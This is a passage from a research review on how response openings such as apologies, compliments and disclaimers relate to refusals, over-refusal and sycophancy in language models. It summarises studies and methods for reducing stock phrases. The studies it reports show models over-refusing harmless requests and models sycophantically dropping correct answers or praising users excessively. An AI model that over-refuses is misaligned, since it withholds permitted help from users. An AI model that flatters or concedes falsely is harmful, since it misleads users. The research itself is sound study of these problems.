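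The table suggests that both the opening and the question affect whether the model refuses. Opening with refusal wording raised the refusal rate from zero to about a third on questions the model would otherwise have answered, but on questions it already refused, every response that began this way ended as a refusal. On another group of questions, a stronger shift made every response start with refusal wording, but the model still correctly answered 53% of those it had originally got right.

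"I'm sorry" had a much stronger effect on Olmo, leading it to refuse 89% of safe requests. This may be partly because "I'm sorry" seldom introduces an answer, while "As of 2023" easily can.

In some models a refusal may take longer to form. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and several Indian languages. Its middle layers represented harmfulness in much the same way in all six languages they tested, even when the model went on to comply, so representing a request as harmful is evidently separate from deciding to refuse it.

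When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened this harmfulness signal in the middle layers for a single step, the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output. When they strengthened it at every step of the response, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously complied with, and only 4% of harmless ones. They conclude that the model builds its refusal as it writes the response.

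This seems to conflict with Kazei's results, where a single shift was enough to change the opening. But Kazei applied the shift in the last layer, right before the model chose a word, and most of the resulting openings didn't lead to a refusal. Sarvam-30B also reasons before it answers, so an early signal has to last through more text. Kompella and Mahajan tested the step-by-step effect only on Sarvam-30B.

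### Repetitive refusals and over-refusal

If an apology tends to bring a refusal with it, a model that has learned to apologise too readily will also refuse too readily. Safety training could encourage this, because its example refusals repeat themselves so much. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured the repetition in about 100,000 responses from each of three safety datasets and one general dataset. (This is a different Liu from the one who studied reasoning length.)

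| Responses from | Word entropy | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 4.8% |
| Tülu 3, safety examples | 10.05 | 10.3% |
| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 15.2% |
| Tülu 3, general examples | 12.05 | 20.5% |

Entropy describes how evenly the responses use their vocabulary. If the unit is bits, 9.18 corresponds to about 580 equally common words and 12.05 to about 4,200. The last column counts how many of the two-word sequences are distinct, so a low figure means the same pairs recur often. All three safety datasets are more repetitive than the general one, though WildGuardMix is much closer to it than WildJailbreak is.

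Liu and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures with increasing shares of safety data. They report that the false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% with 40% safety data and 97% with only safety data.

This is weak evidence that repetition causes over-refusal, because a larger share of safety data adds refusals as well as repetition, and the paper doesn't include a comparison with the same number of refusals in varied wording. The measure is also unclear. The paper defines it as "the precision of rejecting benign prompts", which isn't the same as a refusal rate, and it would be odd for a model trained without safety data to refuse 63% of harmless requests.

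A better experiment keeps the number of refusals the same and changes only how they are written. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) did this by training four base models, each on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals. They rewrote the refusals so that a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" came first, in the middle or last, stood alone, or was missing. The table shows how often two of the models then answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

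| Refusals used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence first, then the reason | 40% | 52% |
| Stock sentence in the middle of the reason | 55% | 57% |
| Reason first, then the stock sentence | 56% | 60% |
| Stock sentence alone | 46% | 55% |
| Reason alone | 65% | 76% |

Moving the stock sentence from the start of the refusal to the end let Llama answer 16 percentage points more of these harmless requests, and Mistral 8 points more. The content stayed nearly the same, so the position of the sentence seems to matter in itself. Removing the sentence and leaving only the reason increased the share of requests answered even more. None of these versions complied with more than 6% of the requests in either harmful test set, though for both models the reason-only version had the highest compliance rate on one of the sets.

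Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon when it was trained on refusals that began with the stock sentence, but gave the steps when it was trained on reasons alone. Kim and Kim think the stock sentence makes a model rely on superficial cues in the request, such as the words "blow up". That makes sense, because training on a single sentence that fits every harmful request does little to teach the model what makes each one harmful.

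Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for such cues in the training requests. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains harmless parts such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training the model to refuse the whole request can make the harmless parts trigger refusals too.

Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from requests and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 4% of these harmless leftovers before safety training and 71% after it, although the training mixture also contained ordinary requests with helpful answers. As GPT-4o reworded the leftovers to resemble the originals less and less, refusals fell to 45%. They detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so the exact rates may be off, but the pattern suggests that over-refusal begins partly in how the model reads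 the request.

### How much of the decision the opening carries

The probes show that the request predicts the outcome, but they don't rule out an effect of the opening. The request may lead the model to produce a particular opening, which then influences the rest of the response.

We can put numbers on this. Let r(x, c) be the chance of a refusal after opening c on request x, and compare harmful requests, H, with harmless ones, S. The difference between their refusal rates is the sum of two parts:

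carried by the opening = Σ [p(c | H) − p(c | S)] · r(H, c)

not carried by the opening = Σ p(c | S) · [r(H, c) − r(S, c)]

where each sum runs over all openings. The upper line gives the drop in refusals of harmful requests if the model opened them the way it opens harmless ones. The lower line gives the difference that remains when both kinds of request get the same openings.

Suppose an assistant apologises at the start of 95% of its responses to harmful requests and 5% of its responses to harmless ones, and begins the rest with a helpful phrase. Suppose also that it continues from these openings as the base model Olmo-3-7B did on XSTest. It would then refuse 95.3% of harmful requests and 7.9% of harmless ones, a difference of 87.4 points. The opening accounts for 73.5 of those points, or 84%.

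Knowing only whether a request is harmful would let you predict this assistant's behaviour about 94% of the time, before it wrote a word. A probe would do very well on it, and yet most of the decision would still depend on the opening. (The 95% and 5% are invented, and a model with safety training may continue quite differently from a base model.)

If a reasoning model starts its preamble with the same word on every request, p(c | H) equals p(c | S), so that word carries no information about the request. It could still make the model more or less likely to refuse in general, but it can't explain why the model refuses one request and not another.

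An experiment to measure these shares in a post-trained model would go roughly like this:

1. Sample many responses to each request, and record how each one opens and whether it refuses.
2. Supply the openings that the model wrote for harmful requests to harmless ones, and the other way round, then sample several continuations of each.
3. Calculate both parts of the difference, starting once from the harmful requests and once from the harmless ones.

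An opening can be important for a refusal without being enough to produce one, so tests that start from questions the model would have answered can give different results from tests that start from questions it would have refused. In Kazei's test, adding the refusal wording to the first kind raised refusals by about 30 points, while mostly removing it from the second kind lowered them by 60.

The experiment should use openings that the model has some real chance of writing on both kinds of request. For requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, step 2 isn't even necessary, since the model already draws its openings at random. If q is the refusal rate after each opening and q̄ is the overall rate for that request, then

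q̄(1 − q̄) = variance of q between openings + average of q(1 − q)

The variance between openings measures how much of the outcome depends on the opening, and the average of q(1 − q) measures how much depends on later words. If a model refuses a request half the time, always after an apology and never otherwise, the left side is 0.25 and the opening accounts for all of it. Ri and colleagues could make the same calculation from their samples, using the first 20% of the reasoning instead of the opening. Their continuation variance is four times the last term, so the variance between different early reasoning on the same request would show how much of the outcome depends on that reasoning and how much was already settled by the request.

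## Apologies, praise and disclaimers: whether they change the answer that follows

When the base model Olmo-3-7B begins with "I'm sorry", a refusal nearly always follows. Assistants also apologise when a user disputes something they have said, but what follows those apologies is much harder to predict. In an example from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), a user objects to the claim that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The model replies "You are right!", repeats that the wall fell in 1989, and apologises for the error.

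### What models do when a user objects

Alnasser and colleagues prepared 210 questions in seven domains, including health, law and history. The questions asked for facts, explanations or advice. After the model answered, a scripted user challenged the answer with statements ranging from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". Combining the questions and challenges gave 2,310 scenarios. The study tested 14 models, from 7-billion-parameter open models to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which produced 32,340 replies.

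Llama 3.3 70B labelled each reply for what happened to the original claim, how the replying model handled the disagreement socially, and whether it apologised. Its apology labels matched a human expert's on 97% of 320 replies. Its labels for the claim matched on only 71%, but two human experts agreed with each other about as often (69%). The disagreements arose mostly because it is hard to say how far a claim has been softened.

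The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. They validated the user by apologising, praising them or taking their side in 85.1% of replies, and openly resisted in 2.3%.

An explicit apology appeared in 32.7% of replies. Of these, 58.7% kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of replies without an apology (odds ratio 0.66). An apology is therefore a poor sign that the model has changed its answer. The model also often apologized for mistakes it had not made, since about 96% of its first answers to the factual questions were correct.

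### Why the gap may not be an effect of apologising

Replies with and without apologies often followed different challenges and came from different models, so the odds ratio doesn't by itself show that an apology makes a model somewhat more likely to give in. The models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B and Grok 4.1 kept their claim in more than 85% of their apologetic replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B conceded in most of theirs.

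Differences between models could produce the whole gap. Suppose one model apologises in 20% of its replies and keeps its claim 80% of the time, whether it has apologised or not. Another apologises in 45% and keeps its claim 50% of the time, again regardless. If each writes half the replies, then

with an apology: (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.50) / 0.65 = 59%

without an apology: (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.50) / 1.35 = 68%

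These invented figures come very close to the real ones, even though apologising has no effect on either model in the example. Confounding could also hide a real effect. If the models that apologise most were also the least likely to change their answers, the pooled gap would be smaller than the true one.

A model's random sampling helps little in studying apologies, though it can stand in for an experiment on refusals. Alnasser and colleagues collected one reply per scenario, with little randomness. When they reran 18 scenarios five times on three small models, the apology label was 96% to 99% stable. Whether a model apologises seems to depend almost entirely on the model and the challenge, so an experimenter would have to supply the apology to learn how it affects the rest of the answer.

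The label also covers the whole reply. In the Berlin Wall example, the apology comes last, after the model has already repeated its claim.

### Praise and agreement inside the model

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal states to change how much it praised the user, and checked whether its answers changed too. The user stated a belief about the answer to a simple arithmetic or factual question that the model could answer correctly. The researchers counted agreement with a false belief as sycophantic and agreement with a true one as genuine. They varied praise, such as "You are brilliant", separately from both kinds of agreement.

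For each behaviour they computed a direction in the model's internal states:

w = (average state with the behaviour) − (average state without it)

They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The similarity between the direction for praise and each of the agreement directions stayed below 0.2 in every layer. The model evidently distinguishes agreeing with a truth from agreeing with a falsehood, even when the two replies look alike.

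Separate directions could still affect the same behaviour, so Vennemeyer and colleagues added a multiple of each direction to the model's state as it wrote. The table gives the average change in the steered behaviour, in percentage points, followed by the largest average change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
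| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

In the Qwen models, more praise left the answers almost unchanged. This is some of the best available evidence that praise doesn't commit a model to agreeing, because any praise the model wrote before its answer could have influenced it. Llama is a partial exception, since a large rise in praise came with a shift of about 8 points in one kind of agreement.

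The questions in this test were so easy that the unsteered models almost never agreed with a false belief, so a small effect of praise might not have changed their answers. But Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered praise on harder questions about common misconceptions, where Qwen3-30B already agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies, and found no measurable effect on agreement there either.

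Steering doesn't always separate the behaviours this well. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a steering direction meant to reduce sycophancy. Steering lowered agreement with well-established facts by only 3 points when the prompt set up a chat between casual friends, but from 100% to 70% when the prompt was neutral. A result from one kind of conversation may therefore not hold in another.

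Compliments are also a poor guide to how good the user's contribution was. In a later study, *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) estimated how much praise each contribution deserved, given its quality and the user's expected ability. From the least to the most deserving tenth of cases, deserved praise rose about 200-fold, but GPT-5.4's praise rose only about fourfold. Adding "What do you think?" to messages with the same contributions raised the share of Qwen3-30B's replies with excessive praise from 20.4% to 37.7%. How much praise is excessive is partly a matter of taste, but the estimates agreed fairly well with the judgements of two experienced teachers who had no part in developing the method.

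None of this shows whether opening with "You're right" changes the answer. Unlike "You are brilliant", which is about the user and compatible with any answer, "You're right" endorses the user's claim, so staying consistent with it would push a model toward agreeing.

### A model can give in without a social opening

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied how a user's opinion changes a model's answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions, with and without a sentence in which the user named a wrong option, and kept the questions where adding the sentence changed the model's answer from right to wrong. They ran the same tests on Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B and got consistent results.

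They copied the model's state at the last token from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. If Δ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the user's answer, the recovery is

(Δ after copying − Δ with the opinion) / (Δ without the opinion − Δ with the opinion)

A recovery of 0 means copying at that layer did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. For example, if Δ is 4 without the opinion and −2 with it, and copying raises Δ to 1, the recovery is 0.5.

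Recovery began to rise at around layer 12. To find out when the model selects an answer, Chen and colleagues also swapped the letters of two options without stating an opinion. In that comparison, recovery began only at layer 17. The opinion therefore arrives several layers before the model picks an answer, and it biases the choice. A small set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, carries the opinion. Disabling a few of these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement in Llama and barely affected accuracy on questions that stated no opinion.

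The paper describes this as happening at the final token of the prompt. In the main experiment, that token was the bracket in a supplied opening, "I believe the answer is (", so the result doesn't show that the model is swayed before there is any opening. "Earlier" here means in an earlier layer of the computation for the next token, not earlier in the text. The experiment does show that a model can give in without an apology or compliment. The opening was the same in both runs, so it can't explain why the answers differed. This comparison doesn't show whether "You're right" would have made the model give in more often.

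The heads that carry a stated opinion were not the main ones involved when the user only asked "Are you sure?" The early heads' effects in the two cases had a correlation of just 0.27. Several heads involved in the second case seemed to suppress the original answer without promoting a particular replacement. Many of the challenges in the disagreement study are like "Are you sure?", which may help explain why models there dropped their claim ten times as often as they replaced it.

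### Where reasoning models give in

Models that reason in writing have more opportunity to shift toward a user's wrong answer. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentence in the reasoning where this shift happens. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each conversation ended with a school science question to which the user suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko sampled 20 completions from before each sentence of the reasoning and 20 from after it, and called the sentence a sycophantic anchor if accuracy was at least 50 percentage points lower in the second set.

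In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests tidal waves as the answer to a question about earthquakes and volcanoes. The model favours the right answer at first. In its fifth sentence, it cites the destroyed village as a reason to lean towards tidal waves, and it then favours that answer.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, anchors were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the reasoning. This is usually after a first word such as "Okay" but well before the final answer begins. If the model has already settled on the user's answer by then, a "You're right" at the start of the final answer expresses that decision and can't have caused it.

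The word "anchor" may overstate what these sentences do, though. Duszenko counted 1,462 anchors in Llama's reasoning, but the paper's percentages imply that only about 140 pieces of reasoning contained any, an average of at least ten each. Accuracy can't fall by 50 points ten times unless it recovers in between. Either the likely answer keeps changing, in which case no single sentence determines the outcome, or the labels measure something other than what the definition describes.

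Duszenko also trained probes to predict sycophancy. They were right 55% to 68% of the time at the last token of the prompt and 73% to 78% of the time at the anchor, compared with 50% for guessing. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt. This can be reconciled with the tracing study, which seems to conflict with it. All of Duszenko's prompts contained a wrong suggestion, so a model's state could represent the suggestion every time without indicating whether the model would eventually accept it. Chen and colleagues also studied models that answered immediately, without reasoning that could have led them to reject the suggestion.

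### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to supply "You're right" or a compliment as the opening and measure whether the answer changes. The closest is *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which studied requests that contained a false statement, such as a student asking for study resources about it. Starting the response with "Wait a minute" made models more likely to challenge the statement. In English, some models challenged it as often as when they were asked directly whether it was true. The opening also led models to object to some true statements.

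So a short opening can change whether a model challenges a user. But "Wait a minute" expresses doubt, and its effect doesn't show that an agreeable opening has the opposite effect. An agreeable opening evidently doesn't prevent a correction. When the models wrote their own openings, 29.4% of responses to these requests contained both affirmation and pushback, and the affirmation usually came first.

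An opening that contains an answer constrains the rest of the response more. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) showed a model its earlier reasoning and answer before it answered again. This protected correct answers from bad advice, even when the text was attributed to someone else, but it also made wrong answers harder to correct. "You're right" falls somewhere between a compliment and an answer, because it accepts the user's claim without stating it.

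A direct test could go like this:

1. Have a model answer factual questions, then have a user object. The objection should be mistaken on questions the model got right and justified on questions it got wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) already has materials for the mistaken objections, with 1,000 questions that all its models answered correctly and 11 ways of challenging the answer.
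2. Begin the model's reply with "I'm sorry", "You're right", "Good point" or a neutral phrase such as "Looking at this again", and let it continue. Include replies with no supplied opening, to check how likely the model is to write each one itself.
3. Remove the supplied words and judge only the answer the model ends up giving. This step matters because graders can react to the opening. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) say that "You are right" followed by a correction often counts as sycophancy.
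4. Compare the openings on the same questions.

If "You're right" makes the model change its answer about equally often whether the user is right or wrong, the phrase has triggered a routine of switching answers. If the model instead writes "You're right to check, but the answer is still 1989" when the user is wrong, the opening only softens the disagreement. Distinguishing between models keeping their original claim 65% and 60% of the time would require about 1,500 independent replies per opening, which takes little compute with open models.

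With a reasoning model, the experimenter should supply the opening once at the start of the reasoning and once at the start of the final answer. Duszenko's results suggest that the opening would matter less in the second position.

### Disclaimers and the advice that comes with them

A disclaimer can add a warning to otherwise unchanged advice, or it can replace the advice. Counting disclaimers doesn't show which it did. The disagreement study offers some indirect evidence because it recorded when a model deferred to an outside authority, often by telling the user to see a doctor or lawyer. Models deferred in 28.3% of replies about advice (57.3% for health advice), but in only 5.7% of replies about facts.

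Alnasser and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how closely such labels are related. V is 0 when two labels are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Whether the model kept its claim was moderately related to where it placed authority, with a V of at least 0.30, but had little relation to whether it apologized, with a V of 0.09. A referral is therefore a better sign of changed advice than an apology is.

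In one example, a model suggests ibuprofen or naproxen for frequent migraines but, when challenged, only recommends talking to a doctor. In another, the model apologises, says that as an AI it isn't authorised to give medical advice, and withdraws its suggestion. These disclaimers replaced the original advice. That isn't necessarily a bad outcome, since seeing a doctor is probably the right advice for someone who has migraines several times a week.

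These figures have the same weakness as the ones for apologies. Some scripted users said things like "You're not qualified to advise on this", which invites both a disclaimer and a retreat, so the disclaimer needn't have caused the retreat. The labels also don't record whether the disclaimer came before the retreat.

Supplying the disclaimer as the start of the response would separate these possibilities. The exact wording would probably matter a great deal, because "I'm not a doctor, but" leads into advice, while "I'm not a doctor, so" leads into declining to give any. A fair test would use both wordings and a neutral opening, then remove the first sentence of each response and have clinicians compare the recommended treatments and their urgency.

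### What the openings do to the reader

An opening can affect how people take an answer even when it doesn't change the answer itself. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, 300 people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's response. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutations with no affirmation reliably lowered the ratings. Indirect pushback didn't, with or without affirmation before it, so vagueness may do more harm than an agreeable opening. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect. Even after an explicit refutation, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time.

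People have preferences about how a chatbot apologises. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked them to choose between two apologies. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added a cause, such as a missed time-zone difference, and an empathic one acknowledged the effect on the user. The same correction followed each apology, so the options differed only in the apology itself.

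| Mistake | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Career advice based on gender | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Explanatory apologies did best overall, and about half of the reasons people gave for choosing them mentioned the explanation. In the gender case, the chatbot blamed stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this explanation as an excuse. People who chose the rote apology mostly liked that it was short.

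A developer acting on this would have to make sure the explanations were true, because participants judged how an apology read and couldn't check the stated cause. Ashktorab and colleagues also didn't include a version that corrected the mistake without apologising, so it's possible that many users would prefer no apology.

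## Reducing stock phrases and widening the choice of openings

The easiest way to remove an unwanted apology or compliment is to tell the model not to write it. Developers do this in the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can see which phrases it has tried to stop.

### Instructions not to use a phrase

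The software developer Willison (2024) quotes a July 2024 prompt in which Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to leave out fillers such as "Certainly!", "Of course!" and "Great!". A year later, Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4 never to open by calling a question or an idea good, great or fascinating. The blog post *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025) treats this second rule as a stopgap, because OpenAI's trouble with a flattering version of GPT-4o came too late for Anthropic to change Claude 4's training. The post argues that developers drop such rules once they have trained the next model not to need them.

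By April 2026 the rule was no longer among the tone instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic doesn't say whether training had made it unnecessary. New rules keep appearing, though. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has Claude avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", because they come across as disingenuous. (Elsewhere, the same prompt asks Claude to acknowledge a person's bad experience "proportionately and genuinely".)

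These pages don't include figures for how often Claude used the phrases before and after Anthropic added a rule. The instructions apply only in Anthropic's own apps, so developers who build on the model directly get its default habits. OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins was a similar patch, for a model whose training had started before OpenAI removed the faulty reward.

Instructions like these can fail when the habit is strong. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied this with 2,500 prompts that invite a particular word but forbid it, such as a request for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The instruction clearly lowered the forbidden word's probability when the model avoided the word, but lowered it much less, or not at all, when the model used it anyway. Instructions may work poorly for the same reason on a model that starts nearly every answer the same way.

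A system prompt can supply a new stock response. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes a sample reply to a parent who wants a blue hedgehog on a birthday banner, in which Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison (2026) sent the model that request and got the sample reply back with one word changed (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). Because Willison used the example's own wording, this doesn't show that the model brings up axolotls elsewhere, but the goblin case makes that worth checking.

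### Penalising repetition

Another simple method is a repetition penalty, a sampling setting that lowers the score of tokens already in the text. A value of 1.0 has no effect, and higher values penalise repetition more.

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, tested a repetition penalty on Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes get stuck when writing long lists. When listing the 88 constellations, one model gave Volans for every entry from 48 to 88. A penalty of 1.15 or more reduced the loops in several cases, but at 1.30 "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus" or "I cannot assist with such". The E4B model also failed 22 of 30 attempts at a programming task, and in those attempts its syntax got worse until it reached the length limit. In one, it invented a command called `writable!` because the penalty had made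 it less likely to repeat the real one, `writeln!`. The code was fine at 1.15, and the 31-billion-parameter model's code showed no damage in these tests.

The repetition penalty garbled the wording but did not stop the model from refusing, since "I cannot help with thus" is still a refusal. The penalty also counts only repeats within one text, whereas stock openings recur across conversations, so it doesn't affect the first "I'm sorry" in a new conversation.

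### Finding and training away overused phrases

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, begin by measuring which phrases a model overuses. They have it write 2,000 pieces from creative writing prompts posted on Reddit, then compare the frequency of each word, and of each two- and three-word sequence, with human writing:

ρ = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

The human figures come from a library of word frequencies and a collection of Reddit stories and older books. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do, and "heart hammered ribs" (the count drops small words) 1,192 times as often. The ratio for "Elara" is so large partly because the name is rare in human writing. But the comparison separates overused phrases from merely common ones, which a plain count can't do.

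The next step is to block the listed phrases during generation. Blocking single tokens does too much damage, since a ban on "catatonic" may block every word that starts with the token "cat". The Antislop sampler instead waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared, goes back to its first token, and lowers that token's probability:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The strength s ranges from 0 to 1. The sampler then draws again, only from tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

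If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list, with s at 0.2 and the cutoff at 10%, the word's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "Mural", has a probability of 0.0005, which is 5% of that and below the cutoff, so the sampler still uses "tapestry". It therefore allows a listed phrase when there is no good alternative. With s at 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt asked for them.

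All this going back is slow. The sampler cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 patterns on the list and by 96% with 8,000, so Paech and colleagues also trained the change into the model. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, it might reject "Elara" and accept "Nadia", "Freya" or "Isolde". Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), trains on that one position. If Δ is the logit of an alternative minus the logit of the rejected token, the loss for that alternative is

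log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

averaged over the alternatives with weights that shrink to zero as Δ reaches the margin m. With the default margin of 2, an alternative stops contributing once it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected token. Two more terms keep the logits near their original values, loosely for the tokens involved and strictly for the rest of the vocabulary. When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off the margin, the model collapsed into repeating single words.

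The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma 3 12B, using the same training pairs for both. GPT-5 scored the writing quality, and word variety is given relative to the original model.

| Training | Patterns on the list | Listed patterns removed | Writing quality | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
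| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

At full strength, the sampler alone removed every listed pattern, with quality slightly above the original. Simple token banning lowered quality to 28 on a list of 8,000 patterns. FTPO training on 2,000 patterns lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.0% to 55.9%. On Llama 3.3 70B, a gentler form of the training removed only 66% of the patterns. DPO looks better with a stronger penalty for departing from the original model. With that penalty and a list of 1,000 patterns, it lost less than 1% in quality and removed 75% of the patterns, compared with 94% for FTPO.

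All of this concerns creative writing, but the same steps should work for conversational openings if the counts cover only the first few words of answers to ordinary requests. Going back would take little extra computation because the sampler would discard little text.

### What takes the place of a banned phrase

The removal rates count only patterns on the list, so replacing a listed phrase with a close synonym counts as a success. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models play Taboo, describing a word without using certain others. When the software blocks the forbidden stems, the models have to use synonyms and paraphrase. Taboo is designed to make players do this, but it would be a failure for someone trying to remove a stock phrase. Paech and colleagues also cite work on machine translation in which models got around bans with small spelling changes or related word forms.

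Their software allows for this problem with a second pass that looks for phrases that become overused after the first ban. But the settings they published for the 2,000-pattern list add no new patterns in later passes, so that run apparently didn't ban any replacements. One result suggests that FTPO did more than swap one cliché for another. When they ranked each model's most overused phrases again, the FTPO version of Gemma was closer to human authors than any other model they tested. The ranking doesn't show how heavily the model used the phrases on its new list, and there seems to be no comparable test for openings.

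A model can replace a stock phrase with a new one and still write the same content. Zhang and colleagues, who measured raters' preference for familiar text, show three stories that a model wrote from the words "Without a goodbye". In all three, Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man named Liam is left behind. Banning the name "Elara" would presumably have produced the same story with a different name.

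### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which changes the prompt to ask the model for five responses, each with a probability. The user or a program then picks one. The idea is that a collapsed model still has one most likely reply to each request, but when the request is for a distribution, that reply is itself a set of varied answers. With this prompt, the model responded to "Without a goodbye" by writing about a friend's curt email, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed at the turntables.

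Across poems, stories and jokes, this raised variety in meaning to 1.6 to 2.1 times its level with ordinary requests. Poems from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 45.4% for variety. After imitation training and DPO, the model scored 10.8% when asked directly and about 30% with verbalized sampling, so the prompt recovered much of what training had hidden. Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

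| | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain in variety came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found something similar on questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the possible ones after a plain request for all of them and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. Llama 8B did slightly better with verbalized sampling.

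Verbalized sampling changes more than wording. Zhang and colleagues used it to write 1,000 mathematics questions and trained small models on them. The models' average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.1%, whereas training on questions requested one at a time lowered it to 30.6%. However, the standard form of the prompt reduced writing quality somewhat, and more so in smaller models.

The method probably works because models can describe a distribution more accurately than they can sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked to draw digits from a stated distribution wrote 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. *Sample What You Say* (2026) summarises the finding that the models collapse to one answer when asked for a draw, more so after each stage of post-training, yet can describe the target correctly. In Dierking and colleagues'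 terms, the default has collapsed but the model is still steerable.

Someone who asks a question usually wants one answer, so an app would have to generate five and show one, at several times the cost. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure openings, so all five answers might begin with the same compliment.

### Varying the first word during training

Prompting leaves the model's habits as they were, and reinforcement learning tends to strengthen them. GRPO gives every token in a successful response the same credit, so an opening that starts most attempts collects most of the rewards, whether or not it helped. The method in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* changes only how the practice attempts begin:

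1. Find the first meaningful token of the response, after any spaces and any marker that opens written reasoning. In mathematics this is usually a word like "First", "Let" or "To".
2. Take the model's 20 most likely tokens at that position and pick four of them at random, all with the same chance.
3. Divide the attempts at the problem equally among the four. With eight attempts, each word starts two, and the model continues them normally.
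4. Score the attempts and train as usual.

After training, the model picks its own first word again. In three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on four sets of harder mathematics problems was 5.1 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Most of that gain comes from very small sets. The two AIME sets, with 30 problems each, improved by 6.7 and 4.5 points, but MATH-500 improved by 0.8. The other two models tested this way gained 1.3 and 1.4 points on MATH-500. All three models improved, but the typical gain may be modest.

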